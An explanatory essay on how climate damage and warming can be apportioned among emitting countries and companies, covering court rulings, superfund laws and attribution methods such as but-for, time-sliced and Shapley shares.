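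### Emitters in a German court, and states before the International Court of Justice

Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a farmer and mountain guide from Huaraz in Peru, sued the German energy company RWE in 2015. He argued that global warming had increased the danger that a glacial lake above the city would flood his house. He asked RWE to pay 0.47% of the cost of protection because that was the company's estimated share of historical industrial emissions. A later estimate put that share at 0.38%.

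The Higher Regional Court in Hamm dismissed *Lliuya v. RWE* in May 2025 because it found that the chance of a flood reaching Lliuya's house within 30 years was only about 1%, too low to count as a concrete threat. The judges accepted that a large emitter could in principle have to pay to protect someone's property, even on another continent, in proportion to its share of emissions. But this principle didn't decide the case, and other courts don't have to follow it. The judges also didn't have to decide whether RWE, with 0.38% of the emissions, had caused 0.38% of the danger to the house, a question that depends on the scientific evidence offered to courts.

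In a July 2025 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice, the United Nations' main court, said that a state can be responsible for breaching its climate obligations even though many others also contributed to the harm. An injured state may make a separate claim against each responsible state. The court considered it scientifically possible to determine each state's total contribution to global emissions.

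To obtain compensation, however, a claimant must show a sufficiently direct and certain link between a state's wrongful conduct and the damage. The judges separated the question of whether climate change caused a particular event or trend from the question of how far the resulting damage is attributable to a given state or group of states. They left both questions to be decided case by case and gave no formula for converting emissions into shares of a loss.

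They also said that the wrong is breaching an obligation, for example by failing to take reasonable care to prevent significant harm to the climate, rather than emitting as such. So it seems a court should compare the state's emissions with what it would have emitted had it met its obligations, not with zero. If a state produced 10% of the world's emissions, and a fifth of that resulted from its breach, the relevant amount would be 2% of the world total. A court would first have to decide how much the state could lawfully have emitted, and there is no agreed figure for that.

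### Climate superfund laws

A legislature can avoid most of these problems by setting the shares itself. Mondaq's *U.S. District Court Strikes New York Climate Change Superfund Act* (2026) describes New York's 2024 law, which applied to companies responsible for more than 1 billion tons of greenhouse gas emissions from extracting and refining fossil fuels between 2000 and 2024. Together they would have paid $75 billion over 25 years towards protecting the state's infrastructure, and a state agency would have determined each company's proportional share. A company with 5% of the covered emissions, for example, would have owed $3.75 billion. Liability was strict, so the state would not have had to prove negligence.

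The shares would have added up to $75 billion because New York's legislature fixed that total in advance. The companies did not necessarily cause exactly that much harm in the state. A company just below the billion-ton threshold would have paid nothing, and the law charged producers and refiners for each ton rather than the power stations and drivers that burned the fuel. Vermont passed the first such law in May 2024, but its legislature left the state treasurer to estimate the costs instead of fixing a total.

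Two federal judges struck down New York's law, on 31 August and 23 September 2026. Both held that the federal Clean Air Act leaves states no power to impose this kind of liability and that charging foreign producers would interfere with foreign policy. The first judge, Brenda Sannes, found the law almost indistinguishable from a damages suit by New York City that an appeals court had already rejected. State senator Liz Krueger, a sponsor of the law, replied that a legislature raising revenue is different from a plaintiff suing for damages, as WXXI News' *Federal judge strikes down NY climate change law* (2026) reported. The difference also matters for apportionment, because a levy needs a defensible basis but doesn't have to match the harm each company caused.

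Neither judge ruled on whether the proportional shares were accurate or fair. Claims that could have tested this, including one that the payments violated due process, remained undecided. New York filed notices of appeal in both cases on 23 October, according to Legal 500's *New York Defendants To Appeal Decisions Striking Down New York’s Climate Change* (2026). Vermont's law remained in effect during a separate court challenge, according to Mondaq's *Second Decision To Block New York Climate Change Superfund Act Issued* (2026). That challenge was still unresolved in mid-October, when the law firm Dechert published *New York Climate Superfund Law Struck Down As Federally Preempted* (2026).

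### Climate damages suits in US courts

The Supreme Court may soon decide whether similar claims can proceed under state tort law. On 5 October 2026, it heard arguments in *Suncor Energy v. County Commissioners of Boulder County*, in which a city and county in Colorado are seeking damages from Suncor and ExxonMobil. The decision was still pending on 20 November (Andrée, Christensen and Paul, 2026, *How 3 Pending Cases May Reshape State GHG Liability Rules*). KSUT's *SCOTUS hears arguments on whether Colorado or federal court should hear Boulder* (2026) reported that it was not expected before spring 2027. The justices could also find that they lack jurisdiction at this stage. Only eight of them are taking part, and CBS News' *Supreme Court wrestles with energy companies' bid to block major climate-change lawsuit* notes that a tie would let Boulder's case continue.

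Roughly two dozen local governments and nine states have brought such suits, according to National Law Review's *Suncor v. Boulder Brings Future of State Climate Litigation Before Supreme Court* (2026). State courts disagree about whether the suits may go ahead. Maryland's highest court dismissed three in 2026. In Washington state, an appeals court official refused on 24 November to give oil companies a quick review of a decision allowing two Native American tribes to sue (Adlin, *Oil Titans Lose Quick Appeal Bid In Wash. Tribal Climate Case*, 2026). These rulings do not address how to divide the damage.

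Multnomah County, Oregon, is seeking $51 billion from fossil fuel companies and industry groups over a 2021 heatwave in which 69 people died there. Capital Chronicle's *Oregon judge allows Multnomah County climate lawsuit against fossil fuel giants* reports that the judge let the case proceed because the county is seeking damages from the companies for allegedly deceiving the public, rather than for the pollution itself. Boulder also presents its case as about deceptive marketing.

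Suing over deception may help a county avoid the conflict with federal law, but it changes the harm function. The baseline is then a world in which the companies sold fuel honestly, not one in which they sold none. Their but-for contribution is the damage from the extra fuel people burned because of the deception. This could be much smaller than the damage from all the fuel they sold, and calculating it would require evidence about how consumers and governments would have behaved if they had known the truth.

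## Dividing global warming among emitters with climate models

In 1997, during the negotiations over the Kyoto Protocol, Brazil proposed dividing responsibility for global warming among countries. According to the UN climate convention (UNFCCC) secretariat's review, *Scientific and Methodological Aspects of the Proposal by Brazil* (2001), industrialised countries would together cut their emissions to 30% below 1990 levels by 2020. Each country's share of the cut would equal its share of the warming they had caused. Any country that missed its target would pay a penalty for each excess ton of carbon, and the money would fund projects in developing countries. The Kyoto Protocol set specific percentage cuts instead, and the negotiators referred Brazil's method to the convention's scientific advisers.

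Dividing a fixed cut this way requires shares that add up to 100%. A climate model can calculate the total warming from all emissions, but if their effects are not additive, it doesn't give a unique figure for each country. Brazil's first calculation assumed that warming was proportional to the heating effect of the gases added up over time. This holds only for very short periods. Over longer ones, it gives early emissions too much weight because it leaves out the heat that escapes. edie's *Climate proposal overestimates industrialised countries contribution to CO2 increases* reported on a study that found the original method scientifically incorrect and biased against industrialised countries. Brazil corrected the model, but the more realistic version was no longer additive, so it also needed a rule for dividing the result.

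### Where additivity fails

Emissions raise the concentration of a gas in the air. This changes the balance between the energy entering and leaving the atmosphere. That change, called radiative forcing, warms the surface after a delay.

The first step is roughly additive. The extra gas in the air is the sum of what each source emitted, minus what natural processes have since removed. But the oceans and plants absorb a smaller fraction of carbon dioxide as more of it accumulates. Methane's lifetime depends on the supply of hydroxyl radicals, which break it down, and that supply depends on emissions of methane and several other pollutants.

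The second step is even less additive. Each gas absorbs infrared radiation at particular wavelengths, and as its concentration rises, less radiation is left at those wavelengths to absorb. Enting (1998), in *Attribution of Greenhouse Gas Emissions, Concentrations and Radiative Forcing*, noted that the total radiative effect of carbon dioxide therefore differs from the sum of the partial effects. A standard formula puts the forcing at 5.35 × ln(C/280) watts per square metre, where C is the concentration in parts per million and 280 is the pre-industrial level. If two emitters each add 70 parts per million to that level, their joint forcing is 2.17 watts per square metre. Either emitter alone would have caused 1.19, but removing either one would reduce the forcing by only 0.98.

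Simple climate models usually treat the last step, from forcing to temperature, as additive. But temperature lags behind forcing, which affects countries' shares because much of the warming from recent emissions has yet to happen. A country that industrialised in the 1990s has a smaller share of responsibility when measured by temperature in 2000 than by gas concentrations in that year. The experts who reviewed Brazil's proposal suggested that one could include this unrealised warming by calculating the temperature at a later date, assuming emissions had stopped.

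### The marginal and time-sliced methods

Brazil's revised calculation used the marginal method, which Enting, in *Attribution of Responsibility for Climate Change*, writes as

Tⱼ = ∫ S(t) Eⱼ(t) dt

Here Tⱼ is country j's contribution to the temperature in a chosen year, and Eⱼ(t) is its emissions at time t. S(t) is the extra warming in the chosen year that one more tonne emitted at time t would have caused. S(t) is the same for all countries, so a tonne emitted in 1950 counts the same whoever emitted it, and countries can't change their combined contribution by merging or splitting up.

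However, S(t) measures the effect of one more tonne on top of everything the world actually emitted, so when each additional tonne has less effect than the one before, the contributions add up to less than the total. (Aumann–Shapley shares don't have this shortfall.) The experts who reviewed the proposal noted that one could rescale the contributions to add up to the total.

The time-sliced method adds emissions in the order they occurred. It attributes to each period's emissions the warming they add to what earlier emissions caused, as though there were no later emissions. Unlike the Shapley value, it uses only the actual order.

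A made-up example shows how far methods can disagree. Suppose that warming equals the square root of total emissions, that the gas never breaks down, and that country A emits 75 units before country B emits 25. The total warming is 10:

| Method | Country A | Country B | Total | A's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 3.75 | 1.25 | 5.00 | 75% |
| But-for | 5.00 | 1.34 | 6.34 | 79% |
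| Stand-alone | 8.66 | 5.00 | 13.66 | 63% |
| Time-sliced | 8.66 | 1.34 | 10.00 | 87% |
| Shapley | 6.83 | 3.17 | 10.00 | 68% |

Trudinger and Enting (2005), in *Comparison of formalisms for attributing responsibility for climate change*, compared seven methods and judged the marginal and time-sliced ones best suited to climate change. The marginal method gives equal weight to tonnes emitted at the same time. Time-slicing doesn't need rescaling, and later emissions by others can't change an early emitter's contribution. But time-slicing favours latecomers when each additional unit causes less warming than the one before. In the table, it attributes less than half as much warming to each of B's units as to each of A's, only because A emitted first.

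With realistic emissions, the methods differ much less than they do in the table. Trudinger and Enting found that they typically differed by no more than a few per cent. The differences were largest for regions whose emissions history was unlike the average, as expected, since regions that emitted in the same pattern over time would all have the same mixture of early and late tonnes. For regional shares of the warming in 2000, the choice of method typically produced a range about one fifth as wide as the range that also included different climate models, sets of gases, feedbacks and other assumptions.

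### Why methane is harder to divide than carbon dioxide

Warming from carbon dioxide is nearly proportional to the total amount emitted. *Methane and the Warming Blame Game* (Wheatley, 2025) uses a central estimate of about 0.45 °C per trillion tonnes. Each extra part per million in the atmosphere has less effect than the one before, but the oceans and land also absorb a smaller fraction of each extra tonne, and the oceans take up heat less readily as they warm, so the departures from additivity roughly cancel out. At 0.45 °C per trillion tonnes, a country that has emitted 100 billion tonnes accounts for about 0.045 °C under any of the methods.

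Nothing similar compensates for methane's diminishing effect. Methane has caused about 0.5 °C of warming, or about 30% of all the warming due to greenhouse gases. Its forcing rises with the square root of its concentration. In 1850 the concentration was about 42% of today's, and an extra unit had a 55% larger effect than it does now. The square root alone implies that one more unit today has an effect about 18% smaller than the average unit added since 1850. A small emitter's but-for contribution is the effect of the last units added, so it is also about 18% smaller than an average share.

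Methane also stays in the air for only about 12 years. Dividing its warming in proportion to all the methane each country has ever emitted would count a tonne from 1900 the same as a tonne from last year, although almost all of the older tonne has gone. Wheatley notes that a 2014 study by Matthews and colleagues nevertheless divided methane's warming this way. More recent work uses a conversion formula called GWP*, which accounts for methane's short lifetime. But it is linear, so it is less accurate over periods when the concentration changes a lot.

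### Shapley shares for countries and negotiating groups

Wheatley used the Shapley value to divide the warming from 1851 to 2022 among emitters. Running a model for every possible set of about 200 countries is infeasible, so Wheatley treated 14 groups from the UN climate negotiations as single contributors and added international aviation and shipping as a fifteenth. Fifteen contributors form 32,768 possible sets. Wheatley ran a simple climate model called Hector for each set in 256 configurations, all consistent with the observed warming. These runs, about 8.4 million in total, took 154 hours.

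Excluding carbon dioxide from deforestation and other land-use changes, the modelled warming is 762 thousandths of a degree Celsius (m°C). The Shapley shares sum to this total, while the but-for contributions sum to 739 m°C, leaving 23 m°C, or about 3%, unassigned. That is the warming that about 50 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide would cause, far more than most countries have ever emitted.

The gap varies among emitters. The Umbrella Group, which includes the United States and other large industrial emitters, has a but-for contribution about 3% below its Shapley share. For Argentina, Brazil and Uruguay as a group, the gap is 11%. In a further calculation that counts three countries separately, it is about 14% for New Zealand and Uruguay and 9% for Ireland. These countries' warming comes largely from methane. Wheatley concluded from this pattern that the but-for method is accurate for carbon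 dioxide but understates methane's warming by about 20%.

New Zealand's but-for contribution of 1.98 m°C is an understatement only if one wants shares of the total. It is the model's estimate of how much cooler the world would be if New Zealand had emitted nothing. New Zealand's Shapley share is higher, at 2.30 m°C, because it also counts orders of adding emitters in which the country's methane enters cleaner air. Neither figure corrects a physical error in the other. Wheatley accepts that the division is not purely a question of physics and defends the Shapley value as a method that reasonable parties would agree to, but countries with large cattle herds might not agree, since it raises their shares the most.

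Uncertainty about the climate gives New Zealand's Shapley share a standard deviation of 0.28 m°C, nearly as large as the difference between the country's figures under the two measures. But a configuration that raises one figure usually raises the other, so the difference is much less uncertain, at 13.8% plus or minus about one percentage point.

The estimates are less reliable for contributors that emitted a lot of sulphur dioxide, which forms particles that cool the planet. The share of the group containing China, India and South Africa is 111 m°C, with a standard deviation of 30, while the group's but-for and stand-alone contributions differ by only about 1 m°C. Sulphur can also make the but-for contribution larger than the stand-alone one, which is the reverse of the usual order. In a separate run with the model's default settings, India's but-for contribution was 9.7 m°C and its stand-alone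 contribution was 6.9 m°C. The gap for New Zealand, Uruguay and Ireland barely changed when Wheatley used only the configurations with weaker cooling from particles.

Shapley shares can depend on how one groups the contributors, but here grouping makes little difference because most of the warming comes from carbon dioxide, whose effect is nearly additive. Under the default settings, the European Union's share is 116.9 m°C when most of the other contributors are individual countries and 116.8 m°C when they are negotiating groups.

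Averaging each country's but-for and stand-alone contributions gives a good approximation of its Shapley value with far fewer model runs. With only two contributors, the average is exactly the Shapley value. Brazil's but-for contribution is 22.5 m°C and its stand-alone contribution is 29.5 m°C, so the average is 26.0 m°C, compared with a Shapley value of 25.4 m°C. The average is slightly too high because methane's effect falls quickly at first and then more slowly as emissions are added, so contributions between the two extremes are mostly closer to the lower one.

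### What rescaling leaves uncorrected

Li, Pelz and colleagues (2025), who estimated how much warming each country could fairly cause under the Paris Agreement, made up for the missing warming by rescaling every country's but-for contribution, according to Wheatley. Applying this correction to Wheatley's own figures shows how well it works (all contributions are in m°C):

| Contributor | Warming from methane | But-for | But-for, rescaled | Shapley |
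|---|---|---|---|---|
| Umbrella Group | 18% | 271 | 279 | 280 |
| Ireland | 38% | 1.65 | 1.70 | 1.81 |
| Argentina, Brazil and Uruguay | 69% | 34 | 35 | 39 |
| New Zealand | 71% | 1.98 | 2.04 | 2.30 |
| Uruguay | 78% | 1.15 | 1.19 | 1.34 |

Rescaling almost eliminates the gap for the Umbrella Group, but New Zealand and Uruguay remain about 11% below their Shapley shares. The uniform increase assigns some of the missing warming to carbon dioxide, although nearly all of it comes from methane.

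Rescaling each gas separately would avoid most of this error. If the but-for method captures only about 80% of methane's warming, one can divide the methane part of each country's figure by 0.8 and leave the carbon dioxide part alone. For New Zealand this gives about 2.3 m°C, the same as its Shapley share. This correction works reasonably well here because the nonadditive part of the warming has a known source.

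The choice of method will probably matter more as countries approach net-zero carbon dioxide emissions, because methane and nitrous oxide (which also has a diminishing effect) will make up a larger share of what they still emit.

### Start years, gases and land use

Decisions about which emissions to count can change countries' shares much more than the attribution method does. In *Analysing countries' contribution to climate change* (2005), den Elzen, Fuglestvedt and colleagues found that counting only carbon dioxide from fossil fuels, instead of all Kyoto Protocol greenhouse gases and emissions from land use, raised the share of the mostly rich OECD countries by 21 percentage points and lowered Asia's by 14. Counting emissions from 1990 instead of 1890 lowered the OECD's share by 6 points and raised Asia's by 8. The researchers concluded that policy choices like these generally matter more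 than scientific ones. Skeie and colleagues made the same point in the title of a 2017 paper, *Perspective has a strong effect on the calculation of historical contributions to global warming*.

Wheatley's figures allow a direct comparison between changing the method and changing what counts. The table shows each group's percentage of the total warming:

| Group | But-for, rescaled, without land use | Shapley, without land use | Shapley, with land use |
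|---|---|---|---|
| Umbrella Group | 36.7% | 36.7% | 32.0% |
| European Union | 15.7% | 15.6% | 11.5% |
| China, India and South Africa | 14.9% | 14.6% | 13.4% |
| Argentina, Brazil and Uruguay | 4.6% | 5.1% | 8.8% |

Switching to the Shapley value raises the share of Argentina, Brazil and Uruguay by half a percentage point. Counting land use raises it by nearly four points, as their warming increases from 39 to 92 m°C. The European Union's warming also rises slightly, from 119 to 121 m°C, but its share falls by about a quarter because the total rises much more.

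Including land-use emissions also makes the choice of method less important. The but-for contributions then fall short of the total by about 2.5%, and the gap for New Zealand shrinks from 14% to 9%. This is partly because Wheatley converts land-use emissions into warming at the constant rate of 0.45 °C per trillion tonnes, which adds the same amount to a country's contribution under either method.

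Emissions from land use and emissions of sulphur are hard to measure, and people disagree about whether to count them. If sulphur's cooling effect is counted, aviation and shipping have a Shapley share of about −10 m°C, so they receive a credit for pollution, but without it their carbon dioxide gives them a positive share.

The effect of including land use can also depend on the start year. New Zealand and Uruguay cleared much of their land for farming after 1850, so including land use raises New Zealand's contribution to warming from 2.30 to 3.68 m°C and Uruguay's from 1.34 to 1.93 m°C. Ireland's rises only from 1.81 to 1.93 m°C, because most of its land-use emissions came before 1850, when the calculation starts.

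## Dividing climate damage and extreme events among emitters

If a company's emissions warmed the planet by 0.02 °C, researchers need two more steps to estimate how much of a farmer's failed harvest to attribute to the company. They have to estimate how that warming changed the local weather over the few weeks that caused the loss, and then how much that change reduced the harvest. They call the whole calculation, from one emitter's gases to a measured loss, end-to-end attribution. Emitters' separate effects on global temperature nearly add up to their combined effect, but their separate effects on damage may not.

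### The fraction of attributable risk

Floods and heatwaves happened long before people burned fossil fuels, so researchers often ask how much more likely warming has made an event. If P₀ is the yearly chance of an event at least this severe without human-caused warming, and P₁ is the chance with it, the fraction of attributable risk is

1 − P₀/P₁

Suppose a flood that used to have a 1% chance of happening each year now has a 3% chance. The fraction of attributable risk is 1 − 1/3, or two thirds. Over 1,000 years, today's climate would produce about 30 such floods, and the old climate about 10. Nobody can tell which of the 30 are the additional 20, so the fraction describes floods of this kind as a group rather than any one of them.

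In 2003, the climate scientist Myles Allen proposed basing liability on the fraction of an event's risk that is due to warming. As Callahan and Mankin describe the idea, if warming has tripled the risk of a flood, two thirds of the harm is attributed to warming, and emitters are liable for that part in proportion to their contributions. If the flood did $90 million of damage, $60 million would be due to warming, and a company with 3% of the world's emissions would owe $1.8 million. The victims or their insurers would bear the other $30 million.

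The fraction of attributable risk can be a poor guide to damage, because it reflects how much more likely warming made an event, not how much more intense. Quilcaille, Gudmundsson and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic attribution of heatwaves to the emissions of carbon majors*, estimate that warming made the June 2021 heatwave in the north-western United States 3.1 °C hotter and more than 10,000 times as likely. The fraction is therefore above 99.99%, which would attribute almost all of the damage to warming. But a heatwave 3.1 °C cooler would probably have done some damage too. The change in likelihood is also very uncertain. At the low end of the estimate, warming made the heatwave only seven times as likely, which gives a fraction of 86%. Callahan and Mankin consider the fraction unsuitable for many losses because harm to people often depends on how intense an event is.

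### Removing emitters in a different order

Friederike Otto and colleagues, in *Assigning historic responsibility for extreme weather events* (2017), extended event attribution from warming as a whole to the emissions of particular countries. The share attributed to each country depends on the order in which countries' emissions are removed from the calculation, because the chance of an extreme event doesn't rise in a straight line with temperature.

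Suppose emitter A caused a third of the warming and emitter B caused the rest. A's warming doubles the yearly chance of a flood and B's quadruples it, so the chance is 1% with neither, 2% with A alone, 4% with B alone and 8% with both. Together they raise the chance by 7 percentage points. Removing A first lowers the chance from 8% to 4%, and removing B then lowers it to 1%, so A accounts for 4 points and B for 3. In the opposite order, B accounts for 6 points and A for 1.

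| Method | A's points | B's points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A removed first | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| B removed first | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| But-for | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Shapley | 2.5 | 4.5 | 7 |
| In proportion to warming | 2.3 | 4.7 | 7 |

A's share is four times as large in one order as in the other. Dividing the increase in proportion to warming, as Allen's proposal would, comes close to the Shapley value and equals the Aumann–Shapley share.

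### From a company's emissions to lost income

Callahan and Mankin estimate how much hotter each company made the hottest days of the year, without using probabilities. They start with the leave-one-out calculation that gave Chevron's 0.025 °C. They run it in FaIR, a simple climate model, with 1,001 combinations of settings to cover the uncertainty about how the climate responds. They don't specify whether the omitted company never produced the fuel or produced it and captured the emissions, because the model gives the same result either way.

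Callahan and Mankin then convert global warming into local heat. For each state or province in the world, they use 80 simulations from more detailed climate models to estimate how much the year's five hottest days warm for each degree of global warming. They multiply this number by the company's contribution to global warming. ExxonMobil, for example, made the five hottest days 0.036 °C hotter on average between 1991 and 2020.

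The last step uses a damage function, an equation that relates heat to economic growth. Callahan and Mankin estimated it from regional records for 1979 to 2016. They compared hotter and milder years within the same region so that lasting differences between rich and poor regions would not distort the result. Tropical regions lose more than 1 percentage point of growth when their hottest days are 1 °C hotter. The effect is negligible or positive in regions with an average temperature below about 14 °C. The calculation also accounts for growth recovering in the two or three years after a heatwave.

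Suppose a company's emissions make the hottest days 0.04 °C hotter in a tropical province with an economy of $100 billion. If each degree reduces growth by 1 percentage point, the province loses 0.04% of its income that year, or $40 million. Callahan and Mankin add up such losses over all regions with data and all years from 1991 to 2020.

They estimate that the emissions of 111 fossil fuel companies cost the world $28 trillion through extreme heat in those years, with a 90% range of $12 trillion to $49 trillion. The five largest contributors were:

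| Company | Loss (trillions of dollars) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Saudi Aramco | 2.05 | 0.85–3.64 |
| Gazprom | 2.00 | 0.83–3.55 |
| Chevron | 1.98 | 0.79–3.57 |
| ExxonMobil | 1.91 | 0.77–3.43 |
| BP | 1.45 | 0.59–2.60 |

These but-for contributions sum to $9.39 trillion. Removing all five companies at once gives a joint loss of about $9 trillion. Callahan and Mankin report the joint loss only to the nearest trillion, so the sum of the separate losses could exceed it by as much as 10% or fall short of it by 1%. Even a 10% excess would be small compared with the 61% excess in the example of squared harm.

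A small excess would not be surprising. In this damage function, a company's emissions make the hottest days hotter and also raise the average temperature, which makes each degree of extreme heat more costly. Effects that multiply don't add up exactly, but they come close when the changes are small. If one company raises each of two multiplied quantities by 1%, their product rises by 2.01%. If two companies each do this, the product rises by 4.04%, slightly more than the 4.02% obtained by adding their separate effects.

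### Timing and the start of the count

Callahan and Mankin also removed imaginary emitters responsible for different percentages of the world's carbon dioxide and methane since 1850. Losses rose almost linearly, by $834 billion for each additional percentage point of emissions. This somewhat weakens their argument against proportional shares, that nonlinear effects could make a company's share of the damage differ from its share of the warming.

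Timing seems to matter more. Between 1920 and 2020, Saudi Aramco's products emitted 16.6 billion tonnes of carbon and ExxonMobil's emitted 13.2 billion. Aramco's total is 26% larger, but the loss due to its emissions is only 7% larger. Much of the gap between these percentages is probably because Aramco's emissions are more recent and had less time to do damage before 2020. Dividing the losses in proportion to total tonnes would overcharge Aramco for damage up to that year, although its emissions will go on causing damage afterwards.

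The start date makes a larger difference. An emitter with 5% of the world's emissions accounts for $4.2 trillion of losses if one counts emissions from 1850, $3.3 trillion from 1977, and $2.5 trillion from 1990. Moving the start from 1850 to 1990 therefore reduces the attributed losses by 40%. Callahan and Mankin chose 1977 because that was the year of ExxonMobil's first known successful projection of global warming, and 1990 because scientists were reaching a consensus on climate change around then. The right date depends on whether emitters should pay for harm they may not have foreseen, which climate models can't determine.

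### How uncertain the losses are

The upper end of each company's range is more than four times the lower end. Estimates for single events can be even less certain. Callahan and Mankin attribute $28.8 billion of losses from the 2012 heatwave in the United States to Chevron, with a range of $4 billion to $61 billion. For the 2010 heatwave in Russia, their central estimate is a loss of $2.8 billion, with a range from a gain of about $1 billion to a loss of $7.7 billion. They estimated the damage function from regions worldwide, so it can't give a precise estimate for one country in one year.

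However, an error in the damage function would affect all the companies similarly. If each degree of heat does twice as much damage as estimated, every company's loss doubles and their shares of the total stay the same. The shares are therefore probably more reliable than the total. That would help a court dividing a known loss, but it would not be enough for a court that also had to determine the loss from these estimates.

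The estimates count only extreme heat, not floods, storms or rising seas. They also leave out the benefits of using fossil fuels, which Callahan and Mankin acknowledge courts may have to consider. This is another choice of harm function, since a company's but-for contribution to heat damage may be $2 trillion even if its effect on the world's total income was very different.

### Heatwaves that many producers made possible

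Quilcaille and colleagues studied 226 heatwaves from 2000 to 2023 listed in an international disaster database, and kept 213 after statistical checks. Only nine of the 226 were in Africa, Latin America or the Caribbean, because heatwaves there are poorly reported. Warming made all 213 heatwaves hotter and more likely.

They then divided these effects among 180 producers of fossil fuels and cement, including state producers such as the former Soviet Union. Together, the producers account for about half of the increase in intensity. For heatwaves between 2010 and 2019, the median increase was 1.68 °C, of which 0.47 °C came from the 14 largest producers and 0.38 °C from the other 166. Quilcaille and colleagues did not include the particles released by burning fossil fuels, whose cooling effect reduces the fossil fuel sector's contribution to warming by about 10%. These particles act locally,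 and the amount released depends on the filters that each fuel user installs, so tracing them to producers would be very difficult.

The increase in intensity is easy to divide because the statistical model assumes that a heatwave's temperature rises linearly with global temperature. The increase in probability is not easy to divide, for the same reason as in the flood example. Quilcaille and colleagues therefore average how much each producer adds when the other 179 are present and how much it adds when they are absent. This average approximates the Shapley value, as in Wheatley's figures for countries. They checked whether the contributions reproduced the total probability of each heatwave, and excluded one heatwave, in Cyprus, because its contributions did not.

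Quilcaille and colleagues class a heatwave as virtually impossible without warming if warming made it at least 10,000 times as likely. They report that the former Soviet Union's emissions alone would have made 53 such heatwaves possible, and that even those of Elgaugol, the smallest of the 180 producers, would have made 16 possible.

This does not follow from their calculation. Suppose a heatwave's chance was one in a billion before industrialisation and is one in a hundred now. A producer responsible for a thousandth of the increase adds about one in 100,000 to the chance. That is 10,000 times the original chance, so the producer meets the definition. But if only this producer had ever emitted, the chance would have stayed close to one in a billion. A small producer's addition is this large only because others had already warmed the planet. Including the case without the other producers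 in the average does not solve the problem, because that case still has the warming from everyone outside the group, which was about 0.63 °C in 2023.

The claims also overlap. If each of the 180 producers made at least 16 heatwaves possible, there are at least 2,880 such claims, but warming made only 55 of the 213 heatwaves at least 10,000 times as likely. On average, more than 50 producers could each have made the same heatwave possible. These claims don't contradict one another, because each compares a producer's addition with the tiny original chance, not with what the others added. But they can't serve as shares, because a court that charged every such producer for the whole heatwave would, on average, collect the cost of the damage more than 50 times.

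### Damage per tonne

A simpler method is to estimate the damage done by one tonne of carbon dioxide and multiply it by the number of tonnes emitted. Burke, Zahid and colleagues (2026) do this in *Quantifying climate loss and damage consistent with a social cost of carbon*. They extend the social cost of carbon, which is the future damage from emitting one more tonne today, to tonnes emitted in the past. This is the marginal method from Brazil's revised proposal, applied to monetary damage instead of temperature.

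A long-haul flight emits about 2 tonnes per passenger. Burke and colleagues estimate that taking one such flight every year for a decade causes about $24,500 of damage between 2021 and 2100, or roughly $1,200 per tonne. Eating an average American diet instead of a vegetarian one for a decade adds about 8 tonnes of emissions and causes about $9,800 of damage, the same amount per tonne.

Burke and colleagues also estimate that US emissions since 1990 caused $500 billion of damage in India and $330 billion in Brazil. Those countries' emissions may also have harmed the United States, so a settlement might use the difference between the damage each country caused the other. Burke and colleagues caution that the calculated damage is not necessarily what an emitter owes, because compensation is a moral and legal question (Nature Asia, 2026).

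Multiplying in this way would give the wrong answer if the damage from a tonne depended heavily on how much else people had emitted. Burke and colleagues tested this by varying the size of the extra emission greatly around their standard 1 billion tonnes, and the damage per tonne changed by only a few per cent. They also recalculated the damage from US emissions between 1990 and 2020 assuming that all other countries had emitted 10% to 70% less in that period, and the damage up to 2020 fell by less than 1.5%.

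They give three reasons for these results:

- Warming is roughly proportional to the total amount of carbon dioxide emitted.
- Even a large emitter changes global temperature only modestly, given everything else that people have emitted.
- Damage rises almost in a straight line over modest amounts of warming.

As a result, multiplying each year's emissions by that year's damage per tonne gives nearly the same answer as removing an emitter's entire history from the model. Burke and colleagues still remove the entire history for large emitters, for greater precision.

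In the published referee reports, *Peer Review File* (2026), a referee objected to using this method for many countries at once. If each additional tonne does more damage than the one before, the shares add up to more than the total damage, and the referee thought the excess could be very large. The test that cuts other countries' emissions largely resolves this objection for damage up to 2020, since the harm from US emissions hardly depended on what others emitted after 1990. The test is weaker evidence about damage up to 2100, when the planet will be warmer and any curve in the damage function will matter more.

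The same referee doubted that tests within one simple climate model could reveal nonlinear effects, the most extreme being tipping points, and asked for a comparison with a more complex model. Callahan and Mankin found that FaIR closely reproduces the past warming simulated by more complex models. This supports using FaIR to estimate historical damage, but is weak evidence about tipping points that the climate has not yet reached.

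### Lasting damage and interest on past losses

The two teams also disagree about how long the damage from heat lasts. In Callahan and Mankin's calculation, the economy recovers within about three years of a heatwave. Burke and colleagues, who use average annual temperature instead of the hottest days, find that a hot year in a warm country lowers output for at least 15 years, which lets small losses of growth accumulate. They estimate that Saudi Aramco's emissions from 1988 to 2015 will cause $61 trillion of damage between 2021 and 2100, with a range of $16 trillion to $194 trillion. Referees objected, among other things, that seemingly small changes in the assumed relationship between temperature and growth could make the damage per tonne about five times as large.

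People could also adapt to heat better than they have so far, which would reduce future damage. Burke and colleagues found that the effect of heat on economic growth has changed little since the 1960s. The referee replied that this is weak evidence about the rest of the century, because countries will have much stronger reasons to adapt as the damage grows.

Burke and colleagues argue that compensation for past losses should include interest, because someone who lost $100 in 1990 could have invested the money and an emitter would otherwise profit by delaying payment. At 2% a year, the $100 becomes $181 by 2020. A higher rate increases the value of past damage and reduces the value of future damage, so it can change emitters' shares of the total, which a uniform change in the damage per degree would not do. Emitters whose emissions did more of their damage early would owe a larger share.

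### Whose tonnes they are

Callahan and Mankin count emissions from a company's own operations (scope 1) and from burning the fuel it sells (scope 3), so a driver's exhaust counts towards the oil company's total. One could instead attribute it to the driver, who chose to make the journey, or to the carmaker. A similar question arises with trade between countries. If a factory in China makes steel for a buyer in Germany, production accounting attributes the emissions to China and consumption accounting to Germany. Burke and colleagues report both where they can, because people disagree about which is right.

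Either version can divide the damage without double counting, as long as it applies to everyone. Mixing them counts some damage more than once. Burke and colleagues calculate damages for companies, countries and individual travellers, and the fuel burned on one flight from New York could appear in all three sets of figures. Each set is useful separately, but adding them together would count the flight's damage three times.

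Effects along a supply chain are far from additive. Suppose an oil producer, a refinery and an airline were each necessary for a tonne of emissions that does $1,200 of damage. Each has a but-for contribution of $1,200, for a total of $3,600. The Shapley value would assign them $400 each, while a court might charge the whole $1,200 to the producer. The climate response is the same however the damage is divided, so climate models give no reason to prefer one division over another. The methods agree closely only after someone has decided who is responsible for each tonne.

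### Why small effects nearly add up

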